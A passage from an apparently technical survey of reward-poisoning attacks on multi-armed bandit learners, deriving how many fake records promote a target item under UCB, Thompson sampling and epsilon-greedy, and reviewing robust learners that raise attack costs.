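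In simulations with ten MovieLens films, the attacker promoted the least popular film over a million rounds. With δ₀ = 0.2, both the single injection and injections in batches of ten led UCB to choose that film 99.68% of the time. Each of the nine other films gets 346 pulls before the attack on it begins. These pulls total 3,114, close to the roughly 3,200 rounds in which UCB chose a different film.

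Adding the same records at random times reduced the target's share to 0.02%, probably because a few hundred fake ratings hardly change a popular film's average once it has hundreds of thousands of genuine ones.

Dilution is also a problem when a site receives ratings for items it didn't recommend. Zeng and colleagues (2025) warn that if genuine ratings of a suppressed film keep arriving at a constant rate, the attacker may need a number of records proportional to T.

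### Poisoning the data a learner starts from

Many systems start by loading a log of past interactions. In the 2026 paper by Zeng and colleagues, the attacker adds fake records to this log to make UCB choose the target in every round after the start. The cost is the number of fake records.

If the target's mean is at the bottom of the reward scale, the attacker has to raise the target's rewards as well as lower those of its competitors. Let R be the width of the scale and ρ be how far above the bottom the target's average must finish.

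**Promoting the target.** By the end, about T genuine rewards at the bottom of the scale have diluted the fake ones. With n_K records at the top of the scale, the target's average is about R·n_K/T above the bottom. The attacker therefore needs

n_K = Tρ/R.

**Suppressing the competitors.** If a competitor's average is at the bottom, its bonus must stay below ρ until round T. This takes 9σ² log T / ρ² records per competitor, or for all K − 1 of them

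M = 9σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ².

Raising ρ makes promotion more expensive and suppression cheaper. The sum n_K + M is smallest when its derivative with respect to ρ is zero, which gives

ρ = (18Rσ²(K − 1) log T / T)^(1/3).

Substituting this back gives a total of

3 · (9σ²(K − 1)T² log T / (4R²))^(1/3),

which is of order T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3). At this ρ, n_K is exactly twice M, so the target receives two thirds of the records.

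With ten arms, click rewards (σ = 1/2) and a million rounds, ρ is about 0.082. The attacker adds about 82,000 clicks for the target and 41,000 non-clicks for the competitors, or about 124,000 records altogether, which is more than 12% of the number of rounds. Over a trillion rounds, the share falls to about 0.16%.

No attack of this kind can do better to leading order. By the last-round argument described earlier, every successful attack needs at least about these two numbers of records for some ρ. Eliminating ρ gives

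n_K² · M ≥ 9σ²(K − 1)T² log T / R².

For a fixed total, n_K²·M is largest when n_K = 2M, so the smallest total that satisfies the inequality is the one above. Any attack with this leading cost must therefore divide the records in roughly the same proportions. Even if the attacker tolerates some pulls of other arms, up to the order of the optimal cost, a fixed share of the records must still go to the target.

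### When log T records are enough

If the target's mean is a fixed distance ρ above the bottom of the scale, its genuine rewards keep its average up, so the attacker only has to suppress the other arms. The cost is then Θ(K log T). In the ten-arm example, a target with a mean of 0.5 would require about 1,120 records instead of 124,000.

The order changes when ρ is (K log T / T)^(1/3), up to a constant factor. For ten arms and a million rounds, this is about 0.05, so a click-through rate of 5% is low enough for promotion to matter.

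The attacker also has to know that the target's mean is high enough. The published construction estimates the mean from the genuine records in the log and subtracts 2β to allow for sampling error. With five genuine records per arm, as in the simulations, this allowance is about 1.97, which is more than the whole 0-to-1 scale. The construction therefore treats every target as if its mean were 0, and the attack takes about 124,000 records even when the target's mean is 0.5. If the target's observed average is 0.5, the log needs about 130 genuine records of it before the estimate minus the allowance rises above 0. An attacker who knew the true mean would not need the allowance.

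### Tests on film ratings

Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested UCB with the same unpopular film they had used for Thompson sampling. UCB chose the film in every round after the start, for every horizon and number of arms they tried. In the companion experiment, the cost and the target's share of the records again approached the predicted values.

The paper compares this with an attacker who waits until the learner has started and then sets every non-target reward to 0. With ten arms and a million rounds, UCB still chose other films nearly half the time. The noise-free condition for bounded rewards predicts this well: with a target mean of 11/669, or about 0.016, each of the nine competitors gets about 53,000 pulls, for a total of 48% of all rounds. The paper counts each such intervention as one unit, so this attack costs about 479,000, nearly four times as much as the fake records.

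### Why ε-greedy can be cheaper here

Against ε-greedy, the attacker can't prevent exploratory pulls, but doesn't have to shrink a bonus either. The target only needs the highest average. Suppose a competitor may get up to B exploratory pulls, all with the highest possible reward. To keep its average below ρ, the attacker needs about RB/ρ records at the bottom of the scale, so the total cost is about

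Tρ/R + (K − 1)RB/ρ.

This sum is smallest when its two parts are equal, at 2√(T(K − 1)B). Since B is of order log T for the usual schedule, the cost is of order √(TK log T), which grows more slowly than the cost for UCB. Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that this attack works when the attacker writes the entire log.

The table compares the three learners for a target arm at the bottom of the reward scale, with ten arms, click rewards and a million rounds. It uses a failure parameter of δ = 0.05 for Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, and c = 1 for ε-greedy.

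| Learner | Records needed, in order | Records in the example | Target's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3) | 124,000 | 2/3 |
| Thompson sampling | T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3) | 161,000 | 2/3 |
| ε-greedy | √(TK log T) | 31,000 | 1/2 |

For unbounded rewards and a fixed gap, ε-greedy had the highest long-run attack cost of the three. Here the order reverses, because UCB's exploration bonuses and Thompson sampling's random draws force the attacker to create a margin between the target and the other arms, and this has a high attack cost when the target is at the bottom of the reward scale. The attack doesn't stop ε-greedy from exploring, however. In the paper's simulations, the learner chose the target every time it acted greedily but still pulled the other arms when exploring.

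## Learners designed to make attacks more expensive

Learners built to withstand attacks usually have a regret bound that holds for every attack with a total budget of up to C. Such a bound also implies a minimum attack cost. A successful attack makes the learner pull an inferior arm in nearly every round, so its regret is about ΔT, where Δ is the gap. If the bound for a budget C is lower than ΔT, no attack with that budget can succeed. Setting the bound equal to ΔT and solving for C gives the minimum cost.

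Wang and colleagues prove two such bounds against a strong attacker, for K arms with rewards between 0 and 1. The costs in the last column omit constants and logarithms.

| What the learner knows | Regret under attack | Budget needed for linear regret |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's budget C | O((K/Δ) log T + KC) | order T/K |
| Nothing about C | O(√(KT) + KC²), up to logarithms | order √(T/K) |

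Both costs grow much faster than log T, which is enough to attack UCB on the same reward scale. But no single learner has an attack cost of order T/K. "Knowing the budget" means that the learner receives a number C₀ in advance, and the guarantee covers only attacks up to C₀. A larger attack may cause linear regret.

### Widening the confidence intervals

The known-budget algorithm is a version of successive elimination. The learner keeps a list of candidate arms and pulls each of them once per pass. After N passes, it permanently drops every arm whose average is below the highest average by more than

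2 · ( √(log(2KT/δ) / N) + C₀/N ).

The first term allows for noise, as in ordinary successive elimination. The second allows for the attack, because an attacker who changes the rewards of an arm with N pulls by a total of C₀ can shift its average by at most C₀/N. So if the attacker's total change to the rewards is at most C₀, the best arm survives with probability at least 1 − δ.

The algorithm pulls an inferior arm at most 64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ² + 8C₀/Δ times before eliminating it. Multiplying by the gap Δ bounds the arm's contribution to the regret and turns the attack term into 8C₀, which doesn't depend on the gap. Summing this term over the K arms gives the KC term in the regret bound. An earlier analysis of the same algorithm, published in 2018, had C/Δ for each arm instead.

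The KC term is unavoidable. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of ε and the others give 0, and the attacker changes every ε to 0. With a budget of C, the attacker can hide the good arm for C/ε pulls. After (K/2)·(C/ε) rounds, about half the arms still have no more than C/ε pulls each, and the good arm could be any of them. By then the learner's regret is about KC/2. A weak attacker with the same budget adds only order C to the regret of a well-designed learner.

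### What the learner pays when nobody attacks

The wider intervals also delay the elimination of arms that really are inferior. The table shows the effect for two arms with means 0.5 and 0.2, T = 100,000 and δ = K/T. The calculations are not in the paper and assume that each arm's sample average equals its true mean.

| Assumed budget C₀ | Clean regret | Attack cost, unbounded rewards | Attack cost, rewards between 0 and 1 |
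|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 | 10 | 123 |
| 100 | 655 | 210 | 511 |
| 1,000 | 2,969 | 2,010 | 3,231 |
| 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,010 | 27,850 |

In the last row, the learner never eliminates the worse arm, so it plays both arms equally often throughout.

With unbounded rewards, the cheapest attack lowers the better arm's first reward by

Δ + 2√log(2KT/δ) + 2C₀,

and the learner drops the arm immediately. At C₀ = 0, this cost is again of order √log T, so elimination alone gives no more protection than UCB. The attack cost rises by 2 for each unit of C₀, because the rule allows for twice the shift that is possible. The candidates all have the same number of pulls, so a budget of C₀ can change the difference between two averages by at most C₀/N, and the rule allows 2C₀/N.

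On the fixed scale, the attacker reports 0 for the better arm and 1 for the target until the learner drops the better arm. Elimination is permanent, so the attacker can stop afterwards. This makes raising the target's rewards worthwhile here, although it was futile against UCB.

Each unit of C₀ also adds between 2 and 4 to the clean regret from an inferior arm. This tradeoff is unavoidable in general, because an attacker can mislead any low-regret learner at an attack cost of about twice its clean regret. It is still worthwhile for small budgets. Setting C₀ to log T keeps the clean regret at order log T for fixed gaps, but raises the attack cost on unbounded rewards from order √log T to order log T.

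### When the learner doesn't know the budget

When the budget is unknown, Wang and colleagues divide the game into phases that double in length. The learner uses only rewards from the current phase, so earlier corruption doesn't carry over. It caps the assumed budget at about √(T/K), then halves it from one phase to the next.

Once the assumed budget falls below the true C, the attacker may get the best arm eliminated. By then the phases are at least of order T/C rounds long, so each arm is pulled often enough that the attacker can hide only a small difference in means. The best remaining arm is therefore worse than the best arm by at most about CK/(T/C) = KC²/T per round, or KC² over T rounds.

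But the phases don't seem to raise the attack cost. Wang and colleagues have a version of the known-budget algorithm that stops eliminating arms after a set number of pulls. If we set C₀ = √(T/K), whatever the attacker's real budget is, its regret is of order √(KT log T) for every attack up to √(T/K). The phased algorithm has a weaker guarantee in the upper part of this range, and neither algorithm has a useful guarantee beyond it.

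The attack cost can't be of higher order for a learner whose clean regret is of order √(KT) in every problem. The earlier argument by Bogunovic and colleagues shows this for two arms, and a small extension, which is in neither paper, gives the dependence on K. With K − 1 inferior arms, the same 8R pulls are spread over all of them, so at least one gets at most 8R/(K − 1) pulls on average. The cost of disguising that arm when it is the best falls from 2R to an expected 2R/(K − 1), which is of order √(T/K) when R is of order √(KT).

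A learner could accept more clean regret in exchange for a higher attack cost. Bogunovic and colleagues left this idea for future work. The known-budget algorithm already does this. With C₀ = T^(2/3)/K, its clean regret is of order T^(2/3), and an attacker needs a budget of more than T^(2/3)/K. Wang and colleagues claim the same trade-off for a learner that runs several copies of the algorithm with different assumed budgets and selects among them. Their proof relies on a lemma that can't be right as printed, because it would also give a regret of order (KC)^(1/3)·√T, which the argument for two arms rules out.

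### Pseudo-posteriors for Thompson sampling

Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, apply a similar correction to random draws. For an arm with N pulls, their learner draws from a normal distribution with

mean (sum of observed rewards + C₀) / (N + 1) and variance 1/(N + 1).

This distribution is called a pseudo-posterior. The learner can't compute the true posterior of the arm's mean, because that requires the genuine rewards and it sees only altered ones. The pseudo-posterior instead assumes the case most favourable to the arm, in which the attacker has subtracted a total of C₀ from its rewards. If the attacker's budget is at most C₀, the attack never makes the learner underestimate an arm. Inferior arms also get the bonus of C₀/(N + 1), but it drops below the gap Δ after about C₀/Δ pulls.

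The regret is O(√(KT log K) + KC₀ + K) for any attack up to C₀. If the learner doesn't know the attacker's budget, Xu and colleagues set C₀ = √(T log K / K), which keeps the regret at order √(KT log K) for attacks up to that size. The attack cost is therefore again about √(T/K), up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring noise, the attacker has to subtract C₀ to cancel the bonus, plus roughly the amount needed against plain Thompson sampling. Without an attack, the learner loses about C₀ on each inferior arm.

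The theorem gives no useful attack cost at realistic horizons. Its hidden constant includes 72(e⁶⁴ + 4), or about 4 × 10²⁹, so even for a gap of 1, the regret bound falls below T only after about 3 × 10³¹ rounds. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the constant is large but use simulations to argue that it is small in practice.

In the experiments, each learner played five arms for 5,000 rounds against the attack by Jun and colleagues and against the oracle attack, each with a budget of 25. The regret of UCB and ordinary Thompson sampling climbed steeply throughout. Robust Thompson sampling lost some reward early on and then mostly played the best arm, whether or not it knew the budget. Its regret grew almost linearly with the budget when it knew the budget, but otherwise stayed low up to a threshold and then rose rapidly. We would expect a threshold, since the formula for C₀ gives about 40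 in this setting. Both attacks were designed for ordinary learners, though, and an attacker who knew about the robust learner's bonus might do better.

Xu and colleagues also study linear bandits whose features change each round. Their learner gives less weight to rewards from unfamiliar feature vectors, where a single altered reward would otherwise have the most influence.

### Exploring at a constant rate

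Zuo gives up on sublinear regret and asks the learner only to keep a fixed share of the best possible reward. A learner has a competitive ratio of 1 − ε if its total reward, measured by the arms' true means, is at least

(1 − ε) · Tμ* − o(T).

No learner can keep a share that approaches 1 against every sublinear attack budget. A learner with linear regret already loses a constant share without an attack, and a sublinear attack can cause linear regret in any learner whose regret is otherwise sublinear. Zuo's two learners let the designer choose how small the lost share is.

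The first, the smoothed myopic response, pulls each arm other than the current favourite with a constant probability ρ, and otherwise pulls the favourite. By round t, every arm has been pulled at least about ρt/2 times, so an attacker with budget C can shift an arm's average reward by at most 2C/(ρt). If C is sublinear, this shift eventually becomes too small to make another arm look better than the best one. From then on, the learner loses reward only when it explores, and setting ρ = ε/K limits exploration to less than a fraction ε of rounds on average.

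To keep the learner on an inferior arm throughout the game, an attacker must offset the reward gap Δ on each of about ρT exploratory pulls, for a total attack cost of about ρΔT. Exploratory pulls also explain the higher attack cost of ε-greedy, but ε-greedy makes only about c log T of them.

Zuo tested the learner on two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and 0 otherwise. The game lasted T = 10⁵ rounds, and the attacker had a budget of C = 10³. Whenever the learner pulled the better arm and received a 1, the attacker changed it to 0. More exploration helped the learner identify the better arm sooner but reduced its reward in the long run.

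A noise-free calculation, which is not in the paper, shows the size of both effects. The attacker's budget runs out after 2,000 pulls of the better arm. The arm's average rises above 0.2 after 3,333 pulls, which take 3,333/ρ rounds at rate ρ.

| ρ | Round in which the better arm takes the lead | Share of best reward under attack | Share without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | after the game ends | 41% | 99% |
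| 0.05 | 66,667 | 61% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 33,333 | 78% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 16,667 | 82% | 88% |

Under the same attack, successive elimination with C₀ = 1,000 would keep about 92% of the best reward, and 94% if nobody attacked. It does better than constant exploration because it stops exploring once the better arm is clear. But if the attacker exceeds the assumed budget by enough, successive elimination permanently drops the better arm, whereas Zuo's learner always recovers eventually after the attack stops.

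The second learner uses the quantal response, a model from behavioural economics of people who usually but not always choose the best option. It divides each arm's average by the highest average to get a ratio ψ, and pulls the arm with probability proportional to exp(λψ). A larger λ means less exploration. Since ψ lies between 0 and 1, the learner pulls every arm with probability at least about 1/(K·exp(λ)), however low the attacker makes that arm's average. In Zuo's test, the quantal response showed the same trade-off between early recovery and later reward.

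The printed algorithm uses λ = 2 log(K/ε), but the proof uses λ = 2K/ε. With two arms and ε = 0.1, the first value is 6, which guarantees each arm about one pull in 800 rounds. The second is 40, which guarantees about one in 5 × 10¹⁷, so the theorem's "sufficiently large T" is too large to reach in practice. The smaller value doesn't always meet the target. With two arms and ε = 0.01, it is 10.6, and the learner loses about 2.6% of the best reward at the least favourable gap, even without an attack.

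### Paying for uncorrupted rewards

If an attacker can alter every reward, no learner that relies on those rewards alone can keep its regret sublinear. Rangi and colleagues therefore let the learner verify some of them. In any round, the learner can obtain the true reward of the arm it has just pulled, which the attacker can't alter. Verification would require a secure channel or an audit, both of which cost money, so the aim is to verify as few rewards as possible.

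Their simplest scheme, Secure-ETC (explore-then-commit), verifies every reward until it has identified the best arm with an error probability of 1/T. It then plays that arm in every remaining round and ignores all further rewards. The expected regret is O(Σ log T/Δₐ) and the expected number of verifications is O(Σ log T/Δₐ²), where Δₐ is here the gap in mean reward between arm a and the best arm. Neither bound depends on the attacker's budget, so no budget is large enough for a successful attack.

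Exploration has a small probability of lasting until the end of the game. Secure-UCB avoids the strict division into two stages by mixing verification into UCB, and it keeps the same orders of regret and number of verifications. Rangi and colleagues also prove that if a learner verifies fewer than about (log T)^(1−α) rewards, for any fixed α between 0 and 1, some attack pushes its regret above order log T.

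The number of verifications depends heavily on the gap. For means of 0.5 and 0.2 and 100,000 rounds, the elimination rule above with C₀ = 0 would need about 2,100 verified rewards, or 2% of the rounds. For two articles with click-through rates of 5% and 4%, the same rule wouldn't finish exploring within a million rounds.

If the learner can make only B verifications and the attacker has no budget limit, the worst-case regret is at least of order T√(K/B). Counting each verification as one unit of regret, the total is at least of order T^(2/3), because fewer verifications mean more regret. Rangi and colleagues also give an algorithm for limited B, Secure-BARBAR, whose regret grows like the smaller of C and T/√B, up to logarithms and factors of K. This bound stays sublinear for every C if B grows faster than the logarithmic factors. However, it holds only against weak attackers, since the algorithm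 relies on choosing arms at random. For strong attackers, Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar result when the learner knows C, but they leave the case of unknown C open.

All these schemes need a source of rewards that the attacker cannot tamper with. Such a source is plausible if the attacker controls one step of a data pipeline and the site keeps a separate record of clicks. It is less plausible for restaurant ratings, where the site may have no independent way to find out what a customer thought.

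### Robust learners from 2025 and 2026

No later algorithm seems to improve on the K-armed bounds of Wang and colleagues. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) still cites their paper as the recent work on stochastic bandits under attack. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) notes that guarantees for robust bandits typically assume an attacker who can't see the learner's choice, which means much of this literature doesn't apply to strong attackers.

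The newest result for strong attackers concerns linear bandits whose reward parameter can change in every round. Learners for this problem usually divide each observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it. A strong attacker can wait until the learner happens to choose an action with probability 1/100, and then each unit of corruption counts a hundredfold. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* replaces these weights with estimates that limit the influence of any one reward. For K actions with d features and a known budget C, its regret is of order

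√(dT log K) + dC,

up to logarithms. Linear regret therefore needs a budget of order T/d. Earlier work already had the dC term, so the improvement is in the regret without an attack. If each action has its own feature, d equals K and the minimum attack cost is again of order T/K.

Other recent papers change the setting. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) allows heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme rewards are far more common than under a Gaussian. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) studies a learner that shows ordered lists and doesn't know the attacker's budget. The attacker sees the list but must choose its changes before users click, so it is weaker than the strong attacker.

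*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains a neural network to play bandits while an attacker alters its rewards. Larger attack budgets increased the regret of Thompson sampling and of the same kind of network without this training, while the trained network learned to recover. Networks trained against a budget of 1 were also somewhat robust to budgets of 3 and 5. These experiments come without a regret bound, so they don't establish a minimum attack cost.
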